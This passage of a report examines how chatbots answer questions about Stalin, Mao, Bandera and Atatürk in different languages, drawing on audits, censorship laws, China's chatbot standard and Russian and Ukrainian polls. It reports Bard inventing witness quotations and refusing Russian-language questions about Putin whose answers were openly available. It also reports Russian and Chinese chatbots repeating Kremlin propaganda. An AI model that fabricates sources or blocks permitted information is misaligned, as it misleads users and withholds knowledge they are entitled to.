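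### Training on a model's own consensus

Another approach leaves the pretraining data unchanged and trains the model to give the same answer in every language. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, tried this with everyday cultural questions. In their example, a British user asks a question about literature and the model answers Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish.

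Their definition of inconsistency holds the user fixed. Let M(u, x, l) be the model's answer to user u, who asks question x in language l. The model is inconsistent if there are two languages for which

M(u, x, l₁) ≠ M(u, x, l₂)

where ≠ means that the answers differ in meaning, not just in wording. Under this definition, a model may give a British user and a Spanish user different answers. It may not give one user different answers because that person switched languages.

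In this training, the model first answers a multiple-choice question in eight languages. The researchers then take the most common answer as the consensus, provided at least two languages chose it and no other answer tied with it. Finally, they train the model to prefer that answer in all eight languages, without anyone having to decide which answer is correct.

To measure the result, they used a version of Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

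κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Invalid answers count as disagreement.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.309 | 0.405 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 | 0.658 |

These are real improvements, but much of the inconsistency remained. The training also improved consistency when the models answered in their own words. But it lowered Llama's accuracy on questions about the eight countries in the training data from 69.8% to 62.0%, and made the model follow the user's stated nationality less often. A gentler variant of the method recovered most of both losses.

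Resck and colleagues also read off the answer that each model would give after each of the layers in which it processes text. In Llama, answers typical of the country associated with the prompt language became much more common in the later layers. The language therefore seems to have more influence as the model gets closer to its final answer.

None of these questions concerned historical figures. A problem with applying the method to them is that it favors the most common answer across languages, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model must choose the best short description of Stalin's rule in eight languages. It chooses an answer centered on repression in five languages, on industrialisation in two, and on the war in one. The training would then favor the repression answer in all eight. If the model had instead given the same wrong death toll in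 five languages, the training would spread that error just as effectively.

Some results would also depend on which languages are included, since adding several with similar sources could change which answer is most common. Resck and colleagues warn that someone could misuse consistency training to impose one culture's answers on others. They recommend it only where the model has information about who the user is, because otherwise adapting to the language can be appropriate. Most people don't state their nationality when they ask a chatbot about Stalin, so this condition would often not be met.

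### Translating questions behind the scenes

A developer could also narrow the gap without changing the model. The chatbot would translate each question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back, without telling the user. Questions about Stalin in Russian, Ukrainian and English would then produce nearly the same answer, apart from differences that arise in translation.

Waight and colleagues argue that hidden translation would remove only a visible sign of the influence they describe. The state text would remain in the training data, and in their Llama 2 experiment it also made English answers somewhat more favorable to China. Hidden translation would also make any remaining influence harder to detect, because comparing answers across languages is one of the main ways to find it.

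Users would still notice a difference. Someone who asks about Mao in Chinese would get the English answer, which may well be more critical. If the chatbot also searched the web in English, it would probably cite state media less often.

But the method has other drawbacks. A translator that turns *Holodomor* into "famine" removes part of the question before it reaches the model. The model might also miss local details it learned from Cyrillic text, because of the script barrier that Bandarkar and colleagues found. And every user would receive any errors and omissions in the English answer.

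## Chatbots in public use and the rules that apply to them

People ask chatbots about contested subjects, as the WildChat conversations on Chinese politics showed. Most audits send questions directly to a model, bypassing the public chatbot's search tools and filters, which the developer can change without notice. A few researchers have instead typed questions into the public websites, and journalists have reported individual answers that caused trouble. A news report can establish that a chatbot gave a particular answer on a particular day, but not how often that happens, because reporters have no reason to write about unremarkable answers.

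### The Holocaust in Ukraine in three languages

Stepan Bandera led a wing of the Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists and for a time collaborated with Nazi Germany. Many Ukrainians honor him for resisting Soviet rule, while the Kremlin uses his name to portray Ukrainians as Nazis. He is one of the subjects of *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The audit used 74 questions, asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, about wartime atrocities in Ukraine against Jews, Poles and Ukrainians.

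The researchers collected the 666 answers in September 2023, and two coders compared them with reference answers based on the work of Western and Ukrainian experts. The researchers asked each chatbot each question only once in each language, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The best combinations of chatbot and language gave accurate answers only about half the time. Bard was most accurate in English and Ukrainian, but its accuracy fell to around 30% or less in Russian, partly because its safeguards blocked more questions. Bing Chat did worst in Ukrainian, where it often gave irrelevant answers and had trouble with terms such as "Banderites". ChatGPT varied less between languages and gave more answers that were partly right. For example, it put the number of Jews killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941 at 30,000 to 60,000, when the established figure is about 33,000.

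The three chatbots did not all do worst in the same language, so a shortage of good text in one language cannot alone explain the results. The products themselves must also have contributed. Two of them, ChatGPT and Bing Chat, used models from the same GPT family.

Accuracy also depended on the subject of the question. In English, Bard and ChatGPT accurately answered about 70% of the general questions on the Holocaust, including those about Bandera's responsibility. Questions about atrocities against Ukrainians tended to get the least accurate answers. ChatGPT answered none of them fully correctly in Ukrainian but did much better in other languages.

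Bard's Ukrainian answers included false claims in Bandera's favor. One was that he personally rejected Nazi ideas. Another was that the Germans arrested him in July 1941 because he declined to fight the Soviet Union. The Germans did detain him that month, but because his followers had proclaimed a Ukrainian state without German consent. The answers also included the claim that Ukrainians had taken part in killing Jews only once, in the Lviv pogrom of 1941.

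Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that Bard had less Ukrainian text to draw on and filled the gaps with inventions. In response to more than half of the questions, Bard added false details, including quotations from witnesses who never existed. This explanation is simpler than the alternative, that Bard may have learned an admiring view of Bandera from Ukrainian text, but a few published examples aren't enough to tell which is right. Bard's answers about Bandera in Russian would help, because an admiring tradition is much less likely in that language.

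The coders also counted moralising statements, such as calling an event "horrific" or adding that people must remember it. Bing Chat included them in more than 60% of its Ukrainian answers about atrocities against Ukrainians and in none of its English ones. Bard included them in over 80% of its English answers about particular massacres of Poles, but only about a quarter as often in Russian. Both chatbots' evaluations therefore differed by language, but each percentage is based on only some of the 74 questions, so a few answers could change it substantially.

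None of the chatbots mentioned the Kremlin's use of this history in its propaganda, according to *Misinformation in Chatbot Responses about the Holocaust and Ukraine* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk about the audit. Whether they should have is debatable, since a user who asks how many people died at Babyn Yar hasn't asked about Russian propaganda.

Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, Microsoft has renamed Bing Chat as Copilot, and the models behind all three chatbots have changed several times. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o made fewer factual errors about Russian politics, but still made more in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. The models that Ulloa and colleagues later tested answered nearly all the questions about the Holodomor correctly in both English and Ukrainian. The error rates from 2023 are therefore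 probably much too high for current chatbots, though some of the differences between languages may have persisted. Makhortykh and colleagues have published their questions and reference answers, so anyone could repeat the test.

### Refusals in Russian and an answer that disappeared

Urman and Makhortykh also compared how chatbots handled questions about Vladimir Putin, the Russian opposition, and American and Ukrainian politicians. Bard consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Putin, even when Google's search engine could find the information. Its refusals generally followed the Russian authorities' censorship guidelines, according to data leaked from Yandex, Russia's largest search company.

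That match doesn't prove that Google applied the guidelines, since a company worried about errors or legal trouble might block the same topics anyway. But Bard's safeguards also stopped more of the wartime questions in Russian, so the block apparently extended beyond living politicians. The researchers later found that Gemini restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

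In January 2026, Policy Genome, a project founded by Ihor Samokhodskyi, published tests of Yandex's chatbot, Alice, and five other chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. All seven questions were about the current war in Ukraine, so the results don't directly show how the chatbots judge Stalin or any other past figure. Nilsson-Julien reports in the Euronews article *Russia's war in Ukraine* that Alice refused to answer when asked in English. In Ukrainian it mostly refused or repeated the Kremlin's claims, and in Russian it mostly repeated them.

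Samokhodskyi's *I tested Russia's AI* reports that the Russian chatbot refused to answer 86% of the questions in English and gave propaganda in response to 86% in Russian, which is six of seven questions in each case. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek repeated Kremlin claims in 29% of its Russian answers, or two of seven. The Western chatbots endorsed no Kremlin claims, although some said that who provoked the war depended on one's perspective.

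When Samokhodskyi asked Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, it began by correctly blaming Russian forces, but seconds later a refusal replaced the text. He concludes that developers trained Alice to lie, but in this case it seems more likely that the model answered accurately and a separate filter removed the answer. An audit that questioned the model directly would have recorded the correct answer and missed the refusal that replaced it.

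Alice may well treat Stalin differently from the present war, because the Russian government tolerates no dissent about the war but has a more mixed position on Stalin. Someone would have to ask Alice about Stalin in all three languages to find out.

### Nordic history, where wording mattered more

Language made less difference in a study of Nordic history. For *Whose story wins?*, Pelevina and Mervaala (2026) questioned ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a chatbot from the French company Mistral in Finnish, Swedish and English between August 2025 and January 2026. They asked about colonialism, NATO and responsibility for obstructing climate policy rather than named leaders. The answers differed by language only occasionally. This fits the finding by Waight and colleagues that language gaps are small for countries with a free press, although Pelevina and Mervaala didn't measure the gaps.

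The wording of the questions had a larger effect. When a question implied that NATO's growing presence undermined the security of Indigenous peoples, the chatbots wrote about military land use and local people going unheard. When a question implied the opposite, ChatGPT and Mistral wrote about better infrastructure and healthcare, while DeepSeek remained critical.

One of the clearer language effects came from a misunderstood term. ChatGPT and DeepSeek read *ilmastoestäminen*, the Finnish term for obstructing climate policy, as preventing climate change, which is nearly the opposite. Pelevina and Mervaala solved the problem by adding the English term in brackets. An auditor who hadn't read the Finnish answers closely might have reported that chatbots describe oil companies more favorably in Finnish.

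In this study, the chatbots' answers on colonialism come closest to the subject of Leopold II. They named the Nordic states, the Lutheran church and sometimes mining companies as colonisers, and described how governments had forced the Sámi, the Indigenous people of the far north, to assimilate. But even these answers largely left out the perspective of the Sámi themselves. When questions about oil or forestry didn't mention the past, the chatbots rarely brought up its darker side.

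If chatbots treat Belgian history the same way, a user asking who paid for the grand buildings of Brussels may read about the "builder king" and nothing about the Congo. If this happened in French, Dutch and English alike, a comparison between languages would find no gap. Pelevina and Mervaala revised their questions as they went and had no fixed reference answers, so their study can't show how common such omissions are.

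### Grok and Atatürk

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. On 9 July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of its posts. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities accused Grok of insulting Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic and died in 1938, as well as President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and religious values. Yaman Akdeniz, a professor of internet law in Istanbul, said the case involved about 50 posts. Turkish media said Grok had produced the offensive content in reply to certain questions in Turkish.

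Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reported that Grok itself remained accessible in Turkey. An official statement on Grok's behalf said that work was under way to remove inappropriate posts. Neither report quotes what Grok wrote about Atatürk, so it is unclear whether Grok gave a historical assessment, such as criticism of his record as a ruler, or merely swore at him.

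The case also doesn't show that Grok judged Atatürk more harshly in Turkish than in English, since nobody compared its answers to the same questions in both languages. Reuters notes that Grok had removed other posts that users said were antisemitic or praised Hitler. The insults in Turkish may therefore have come from a wider failure at xAI and had little to do with what the model had learned about Atatürk.

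Turkish courts went further in September 2025, when one ordered a block on Grok's entire X account (Nazli, 2025, *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*). The authorities still hadn't enforced the order nearly a year later, according to *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group that monitors rights in Turkey. The article also describes at least 12 other blocked posts, which included allegations of fake diplomas and stock market manipulation. They concerned present-day officials and institutions, so Atatürk seems to be the exception among the subjects of these cases. Courts blocked four of the posts in February 2025, so the July case was apparently not the first of its kind, although early reports had said it was.

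### Laws that protect reputations

Turkey has a separate law protecting Atatürk's reputation. Under the *Law Concerning Crimes Committed Against Atatürk* (1951), anyone who publicly insults or curses his memory faces one to three years in prison, and the sentence rises by half if the offence is committed through the press. Prosecutors must act without waiting for a complaint. The law's five short articles, in a copy from 2019, don't define an insult or make an exception for historians.

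Turkish courts have applied the law against insulting Atatürk to historical judgments. Bianet's *Prof. Yayla punished for saying Kemalism is regressive* reports that a court in Izmir gave Atilla Yayla, a professor, a 15-month suspended sentence for saying at a conference that Kemalism, Atatürk's doctrine, "corresponds more to regression than progression". The authorities can also block individual web pages and posts for insulting Atatürk, according to *Discipline and punish*, a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW. A chatbot that repeated Yayla's judgment to a user in Turkey could therefore cause legal trouble for its developer, even if it set out the evidence carefully.

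A 2021 Russian law prohibits publicly denying the Soviet people's "decisive role" in defeating Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union's "humanitarian mission" in liberating Europe. Since April 2022, violations have carried a fine of up to 50,000 rubles or up to 15 days in jail (Richter, 2022, *Liability for violation of "truth protection"*). For a repeat offence, a court can suspend an organisation's activity for up to 90 days, which would probably worry a chatbot company more than the fine. The state news agency TASS reported that the same penalties apply to publicly equating the wartime actions of the Soviet leadership, commanders and soldiers with those of Nazi Germany.

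The ban on comparisons clearly covers Stalin, who led the country throughout the war, but it doesn't require anyone to praise him. A chatbot could describe the Terror of 1937–38 to a user in Moscow, because the Terror happened before the war and describing it doesn't compare Stalin with anyone. It would be much riskier for the chatbot to treat the Soviet and German invasions of Poland in 1939 as equivalent, or to describe the Soviet advance of 1944 and 1945 as a second occupation of the Baltic states, though many Poles and Estonians would consider both claims plainly true.

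The first person fined under the ban was a pensioner in Krasnodar. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia hands down first fine for Soviet Nazi comparisons* (2022), he had recommended a book by an art historian to his neighbors in their apartment building's group chat. He had to pay 1,000 rubles, or about $18.

In March 2026, the lower house of parliament passed a newer, stricter law against denying the "genocide of the Soviet people", with a maximum sentence of three years in prison, according to The Moscow Times' *State Duma Passes Bill Criminalizing Denial of ‘Soviet Genocide’* (2026). Putin has since signed it. Historians agree that the German occupiers committed enormous crimes, but scholars have usually applied the term "genocide" to particular parts of Nazi policy, above all the murder of Jews and of Sinti and Roma, according to dpa's *Russia criminalises denial of ‘Soviet genocide’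 by Nazis during World War II*. A chatbot's answer that follows this usage could now violate Russian law.

Russian prosecutors have brought far fewer criminal cases over the memory of the Second World War than over opposition to the war in Ukraine, according to *Необыкновенный фашизм* (2025), a report by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info. Even rare cases can make a developer cautious, because the company can't predict which answer will attract a prosecutor's attention.

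China's Heroes and Martyrs Protection Law of 2018 bans misrepresenting, defaming, profaning or denying the deeds and spirit of heroes and martyrs, and offenders may face criminal investigation, according to DW's *China criminalizes defamation of revolutionary heroes* (2018). China Justice Observer, a Chinese legal website, lists the law as still valid on its *Heroes and Martyrs Protection Law* page. One man received eight months in prison for posts about Chinese soldiers who died in a 2020 border clash with India, according to China Daily's *Courts step up efforts to protect reputations of heroes, martyrs* (2022). It is less clear how the law would apply to an answer that blames Mao for the famine, so a cautious developer might soften such an answer.

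All these laws apply by territory, while audits compare answers across languages. The Ankara court has jurisdiction over an English speaker in Istanbul but not a Turkish speaker in Berlin. If a developer applied Turkish law to every answer in Turkish, millions of people outside the country would also get the restricted answers. Whether a chatbot should obey such laws even inside the country depends on the standard one applies.

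### What China requires of chatbots

China also regulates chatbots directly. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025 and applies to companies that offer them to the public. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. According to the translators' introduction to an earlier version, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the list of risks includes guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the translations, has also translated a draft standard on training data. The first risk it lists is content that violates "socialist core values".

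The standard requires a chatbot to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. A question about whether Mao was good for China should therefore normally get an answer. Developers must also make answers conform more closely to scientific common sense and "mainstream perception", which on Mao presumably means the party's official verdict.

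The 90% rule applies to the text the model produces before any further processing, so a developer can't meet it by adding a filter that deletes unwelcome answers, as Alice's apparently does. The developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers, and the standard recommends doing this through further training on approved examples. Anyone who downloads such a model and runs it abroad would therefore get those answers too. Nothing in the rules on output limits them to Chinese, so they could help explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro favored China in both Chinese and English when Waight and colleagues tested it, but its training data could also explain this.

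The standard affects pretraining too. Developers must test samples from each data source and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Depending on how officials interpret these words, a foreign website with many accounts of Mao's famine could fail the test. It is uncertain how strictly the authorities will enforce the standard. CSET doubts that they can enforce the most demanding measures while Chinese companies are competing fiercely.

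### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI has published rules for adapting ChatGPT to different countries, and is testing a version for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows adaptation to change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI bases this rule on its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which requires an objective point of view. If ChatGPT leaves something out because of a local law, it must say in the answer what type of information is missing and why.

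This rule would prohibit an Estonian answer from giving a different death toll for Stalin's deportations than the Russian answer. It is less clear whether the rule prohibits different verdicts, because it allows the tone to vary. If two answers gave the same facts but opposite verdicts on Stalin, OpenAI could argue that the "balance of facts" was the same in both.

The rule also covers only changes that OpenAI makes on purpose, not gaps that arise in training, as GPT-4o's gap on China probably did. To close such gaps, OpenAI would have to compare its models' answers across languages and correct the differences, which is a bigger commitment than keeping the facts unchanged when it adapts a product.

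Under a United States executive order of July 2025, federal agencies may buy only language models that prioritize historical accuracy and remain politically neutral. The order applies only to government purchases, so a developer can sell the public a chatbot that does not meet these requirements.

OpenAI's promise to disclose when it omits content for legal reasons should be the easiest of these rules to check. An auditor in Istanbul could ask ChatGPT for the main criticisms of Atatürk in Turkish and in English, and a colleague in Berlin could do the same. If the Istanbul answers were milder in both languages and contained no notice, OpenAI may have broken its promise. If only the Turkish answers were milder, and by the same amount in both cities, Turkish law would be an unlikely cause.

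## What national opinion polls show

Polls are the usual way to find out how Russian speakers see Stalin, which matters if an answer in Russian should reflect their views. The polls leave little doubt that Russians and Ukrainians now judge him very differently. Most other conclusions depend on whom pollsters asked, what they asked, and when.

### What Russians are asked about Stalin

The longest-running figures come from the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster that the government has labelled a "foreign agent". Between 17 and 23 April 2025, it interviewed 1,617 adults at home, asking who the most outstanding people of all time and all nations were. According to its report, *The Most Outstanding People of All Time and Nations*, 42% named Stalin, 31% Putin and 28% Lenin. In December 1991, about 24% had named Stalin and 59% Lenin.

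The full ranking of "outstanding" figures, in RBC-Ukraine's *Stalin's legacy*, also includes Isaac Newton (5%) and Ivan the Terrible (4%). The same article quotes Ukrainian sociologists who call Stalin "Russia's national hero" because of this poll, but a respondent could consider him an outstanding tyrant and name him without approving of him. Similarly, the models that listed Mao among the greatest political figures may not have been expressing approval.

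Levada asks about feelings separately, with the question "In general, what is your attitude toward Stalin?" The possible answers are admiration, respect, sympathy, indifference, dislike or irritation, fear, and disgust or hatred. Pollsters count the first three as positive and the last three as negative. Levada Center's *Отношение к фигуре Сталина в июле 2026 года* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 44% of Russians chose respect, 8% admiration and 7% sympathy, for a positive total of 59%. A quarter were indifferent and just under a tenth were negative.

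The list has no option for mixed feelings. Someone who credits Stalin with winning the war but blames him for the Terror has to pick one word, and "respect" is probably the easiest to reconcile with both views. Respect accounts for three-quarters of the positive answers.

The table shows how much the result depends on the question. All the polls are from Russia, and all but one are Levada's.

| Question | Date | Result |
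|---|---|---|
| Did Stalin play a positive role in the country's life? | March 2019 | 70% positive or rather positive |
| What is your attitude toward him? | March 2019 | 51% positive, 13% negative |
| Did the goals and results justify the human casualties of his era? | March 2019 | 46% yes, 45% no |
| Can the mass political repressions be justified? (Public Opinion Foundation) | 2014 | 17% yes, 53% no |
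| Who are the most outstanding people of all time? | April 2025 | 42% name Stalin |
| What is your attitude toward him? | July 2026 | 59% positive |
| Was he a great leader? | July 2026 | 56% agree, 11% disagree |

In the spring of 2019, a Russian newspaper could have reported that 70%, 51% or 46% of the public sided with Stalin, depending on which poll question it used. The 70% includes people who don't feel warmly towards him but think the country gained from his rule.

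The "great leader" question doesn't measure approval either. In 2026, only half of the people with negative feelings about Stalin rejected the statement that he was a great leader. The rest agreed at least partly or gave no clear answer.

The largest dispute was over the two questions about justification. Levada asked whether the casualties were justified by "the lofty goals and results" achieved in a very short time. The political scientist Vladimir Gelman called this a showcase of bias built into a question, as Trudolyubov reported for the Kennan Institute, a research centre in Washington. The Public Opinion Foundation, which often works on government projects, told people that some think the repressions can be justified and others think they can't, and asked which view they shared. Far fewer people said the repressions could be justified than in Levada's poll.

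Wording probably explains only part of the difference between 46% and 17%, because the polls were five years apart and Stalin's standing rose in between. Unlike "political repressions," "casualties" could also include soldiers who died fighting Germany. But anyone who wanted a Russian chatbot to reflect public opinion on the Terror would have to choose between these two questions, whose results suggest opposite conclusions.

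### Russia and Ukraine since 2012

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) asks Ukrainians about Stalin in nearly the same words and offers the same seven answers, so the two countries are unusually easy to compare. The widely repeated figure that 4% of Ukrainians view Stalin positively comes from its 2023 poll, which the Holodomor Museum in Kyiv published. KIIS interviewed 984 adults by mobile phone for that poll between 26 May and 5 June. In the newest poll, of 1,005 people in June 2026, the figure was 3%.

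| Year | Positive attitude, Russia | Positive attitude, Ukraine | "Great leader", Russia | "Great leader", Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 28% | about 23% | – | – |
| 2016 | – | – | 28% | 23% |
| 2021 | – | – | 56% | 16% |
| 2023 | 63% | 4% | – | 9% |
| 2026 | 59% | 3% | 56% | 7% |

As recently as 2012, Russians and Ukrainians felt much the same about Stalin. Russian and Ukrainian answers that matched public opinion in each country would have been nearly identical then and far apart by 2023, although the archives had not changed. The share of Ukrainians who called Stalin a great leader rose from 27% in 1991 to 39% in 2002 before falling, according to LB.ua's *7 українців вважають Сталіна "великим вождем"* (2026).

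Respect for Stalin in Russia began rising years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Kolesnikov (2021) notes in *Russia's History Wars* that the share of Russians who respect him rose from 21% in 2012 to 45% in 2021. He attributes the rise to state policy, the cult of the 1945 victory and disappointment with Putin after the government raised the retirement age.

The 56-point gap in 2026 is far too large to be sampling error. Levada gives a margin of error of 3.4 points for results near 50% in a sample of 1,600, and KIIS gives 1.8 points for results near 5%. Levada's 2025 interviewers visited people at home and KIIS telephoned them, but this difference in method can't account for the gap either.

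Smaller changes are much weaker evidence that opinion has shifted. The drop in Russia from 63% to 59% could be chance, since the difference between two Levada polls has a margin of error of about 4.8 points. Ukraine's change from 4% to 3% is almost certainly too small to be informative.

Ukrainian samples have also changed. The 2023 poll left out Crimea, the parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that Ukraine did not control before the invasion, and everyone who had fled abroad since. If people in the missing regions viewed Stalin more favorably than other Ukrainians did, their absence lowered the positive share. This can explain only part of the decline, because the share calling Stalin a "great leader" fell by 16 points after 2016, when Crimea and much of the Donbas were already outside government control.

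Meanwhile, Ukrainian hostility toward Stalin has softened slightly. The share of Ukrainians with no definite view on whether he was a great leader has risen from 19% to 31%, the Ukrainian outlet ZN.ua reports. KIIS interprets this to mean that Ukrainians reject Stalin less categorically but don't support him more.

### Differences inside each country

Views of Stalin vary between groups of Russians around the 59% average, and chatbot users are unlikely to be typical. In the 2026 poll, 55% of Russians aged 55 or over respected Stalin. Indifference was most common among people under 40, at 33%. Views differed most clearly by media source. Among people who got their information from YouTube channels, 18% had negative feelings about Stalin, about twice the national share, while television viewers were among the most respectful groups.

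Opinion among young Russians has also changed quickly. In the 2019 survey, people aged 18 to 24 were largely indifferent to Stalin, according to The Moscow Times (2019). By 2023, 48% of that age group had a positive attitude toward him and 8% a negative one. A chatbot tuned to young Russian opinion in 2019 would have been out of date within four years.

Obozrevatel (2023) reports that most people in western and central Ukraine had a negative attitude toward Stalin in the 2023 poll, while about half of those in the south and east, where Russian has been most widely spoken, were indifferent. A Ukrainian who asks about Stalin in Russian may therefore be less hostile to him than the average Ukrainian, though still very unlikely to admire him. This is only an inference, because the poll's published results don't break answers down by language.

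### Whether people say what they think

People may not answer honestly when a pollster visits their home or phones during a war. The pressures differ between Russia and Ukraine. Russian law bans some comparisons between Soviet and Nazi wartime conduct. It doesn't ban disliking Stalin, but a cautious person might still guess that it is safer to express respect for him. In Ukraine, someone who is fond of Stalin has good reason not to say so. In both countries, answering "indifferent" is a convenient way to avoid giving a real opinion.

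The 2026 Levada results suggest that there is no large group of Russians who hate Stalin but are afraid to say so. People who tell an interviewer that they disapprove of Putin are presumably less afraid than most, so if such a group existed, many of them should be open critics of Stalin. Only 11% of them reported negative feelings about him, compared with just under 10% of all respondents. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of those who disapprove of Putin are communists who admire Stalin.

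The same results are evidence against a common explanation of Stalin's growing popularity. In 2019 the political scientist Yekaterina Schulmann described him as a folk symbol of iron discipline against greedy officials, and Trudolyubov read his popularity as a sign of discontent with the people in power. If discontent explained his popularity, discontented Russians would respect him more than contented ones do. But in 2026, 46% of Russians who approved of Putin respected Stalin, compared with 44% of all Russians. The explanation may have been right in 2019, when trust in Putin was falling, but it doesn't fit the 2026 figures.

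Researchers who want to measure concealed opinion more directly can use a *list experiment*. They split the sample at random. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a car", and reports only how many are true. The other half sees the same four plus "I respect Stalin". Nobody has to reveal which statements they accepted, so there is less reason to lie. The estimate is

share who respect Stalin = average count with the fifth statement − average count without it

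As a made-up example, if the averages were 2.45 and 2.00, the difference would mean that 45% of respondents respect Stalin. If 59% said they did when asked directly, fear or conformity would have added about 14 points.

Asking indirectly gives a less precise estimate than asking directly. With 800 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(1/800 + 1/800), or about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether Russian enthusiasm is mostly pretence, but not whether the true figure in Ukraine is 3% or 8%. The Levada and KIIS questions are all direct, so neither series can separate sincere answers from cautious ones.

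Even a perfect list experiment would not remove the influence of censorship, because people can sincerely believe what they learned from censored media. Kolesnikov reports, for example, that 40% of Russians agreed in 2005 that Stalin's purges had decimated the Red Army's leadership before the war, but only 17% did in 2021. This is a belief about an event, and new evidence does not explain the change. A chatbot that followed public opinion on this question would become less accurate as the public forgot.

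### Social media posts are not a poll

Models learn from what people write, which can differ from what people tell pollsters. The headline figure in the bne IntelliNews article on Stalin, that only 2% of Russians condemn him, comes from social media posts. The research firm Sidorin Lab analysed more than 60,000 mentions of new Stalin monuments between May and July 2025 and classed 49% as positive, 49% as neutral and 2% as negative.

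The 49% positive figure doesn't fit the article's breakdown. About 45,000 of the mentions concerned a relief in a Moscow metro station, and only 18% of those were positive. Most Russians who wrote about the relief took no side. Even if all the remaining posts had been positive, the total would have stayed below 40%. The 49% seems to be a simple average of the percentages for three monuments, which gives a statue in Vologda as much weight as the far more discussed relief in Moscow.

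Of the posts about the repressions that the firm analysed, it classed 86% as neutral, 7% as defending the repressions as necessary and 7% as strongly critical. It also found that critical public figures had been heard less since the war in Ukraine began. A model trained on such posts would learn to write about the Terror in Russian in a flat, neutral way, with less enthusiasm than the polls might suggest and less condemnation than one would expect from a Ukrainian source.

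### Forty figures in 37 countries

National polls seldom ask about foreign leaders. The best source for comparisons across many countries is the World History Survey, in which 6,902 university students in 37 countries rated 40 historical figures from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive), with 4 as neutral. *"Heroes" and "Villains" of World History across Cultures* (Hanke, Liu and colleagues, 2015) analyses the results. Translators put the questionnaire into each country's prevalent language, then translated it back to check it. Most of the answers date from 2007 and 2008.

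The survey is one of the few sources that put Mao, Stalin and two figures associated with empire on a single scale. The table also gives the intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how far countries disagree:

ICC = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

The ICC would be 0 if every country had the same average rating, and 1 if people within each country all agreed and ratings differed only between countries.

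| Figure | Average rating | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 6.11 | 0.06 |
| Christopher Columbus | 5.03 | 0.07 |
| Winston Churchill | 4.62 | 0.09 |
| Deng Xiaoping | 4.10 | 0.18 |
| Lenin | 3.66 | 0.15 |
| Mao | 3.50 | 0.19 |
| Stalin | 2.84 | 0.21 |
| Saddam Hussein | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Adolf Hitler | 1.76 | 0.16 |

Stalin and Mao have two of the highest ICCs on the list, so countries disagree about them in a way that they don't about Einstein. But Stalin's ICC of 0.21 means that only about a fifth of the variation in his ratings lies between countries, and the rest lies between students in the same country. Some of that remaining variation is guesswork, since the instructions told students to rate every name even if they knew little about it. Still, nationality seems to be a rather weak predictor of what someone thinks of Stalin, and language alone would usually be a weaker one.

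Hanke and colleagues largely failed to find dimensions of judgment that all the countries shared. People across the countries widely agreed that scientists and peaceful humanitarians are admirable, but they agreed less about villains. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that some national accounts excuse leaders such as Mao and Stalin as men who made mistakes but also made the hard choices needed to build a nation.

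The averages need careful interpretation. Each country counts equally, so China contributes one thirty-seventh of Mao's 3.50, which mostly reflects foreigners' views of him. The survey is also nearly two decades old, and its respondents were students with an average age of about 22. They rated George W. Bush, then president of the United States, at 2.58, below Stalin. That seems unlikely to be a considered judgment of the two men's records, and it shows how strongly current events can affect such ratings.

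### What the survey adds on Mao

No independent pollster seems to publish a regular series on Mao in China like Levada's on Stalin. The World History Survey offers indirect evidence. Hanke and colleagues sorted the students into four groups by how they rated 28 figures. Two groups of "Idealists", one secular and one religious, rated humanitarians very high and communist dictators very low. "Historical Indifferents" rated nearly every figure near the middle of the scale. "Political Realists" rated communist dictators and conquerors somewhat positively, and also admired scientists and humanitarians. The researchers argued about the group names for two months and call them highly interpretive.

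Political Realists made up 16% of the whole sample and 82% of the 182 Chinese students. Tunisia had the next highest share, at 66%. The Chinese result makes a broadly favorable view of Mao likely in that sample, but it does not mean that 82% of the students admired him, because the groups are based on many historical figures at once.

The questionnaires were anonymous, which should have made the students less afraid to answer honestly. But they filled them in at universities, in a country where the ruling party has an official verdict on Mao, and they had grown up with schoolbooks that teach that verdict. Their answers are probably mostly sincere, but they can't show what Chinese students would think if accounts of the famine circulated freely. They also don't represent the views of older people who lived through the famine, or of villagers, whose families suffered most.

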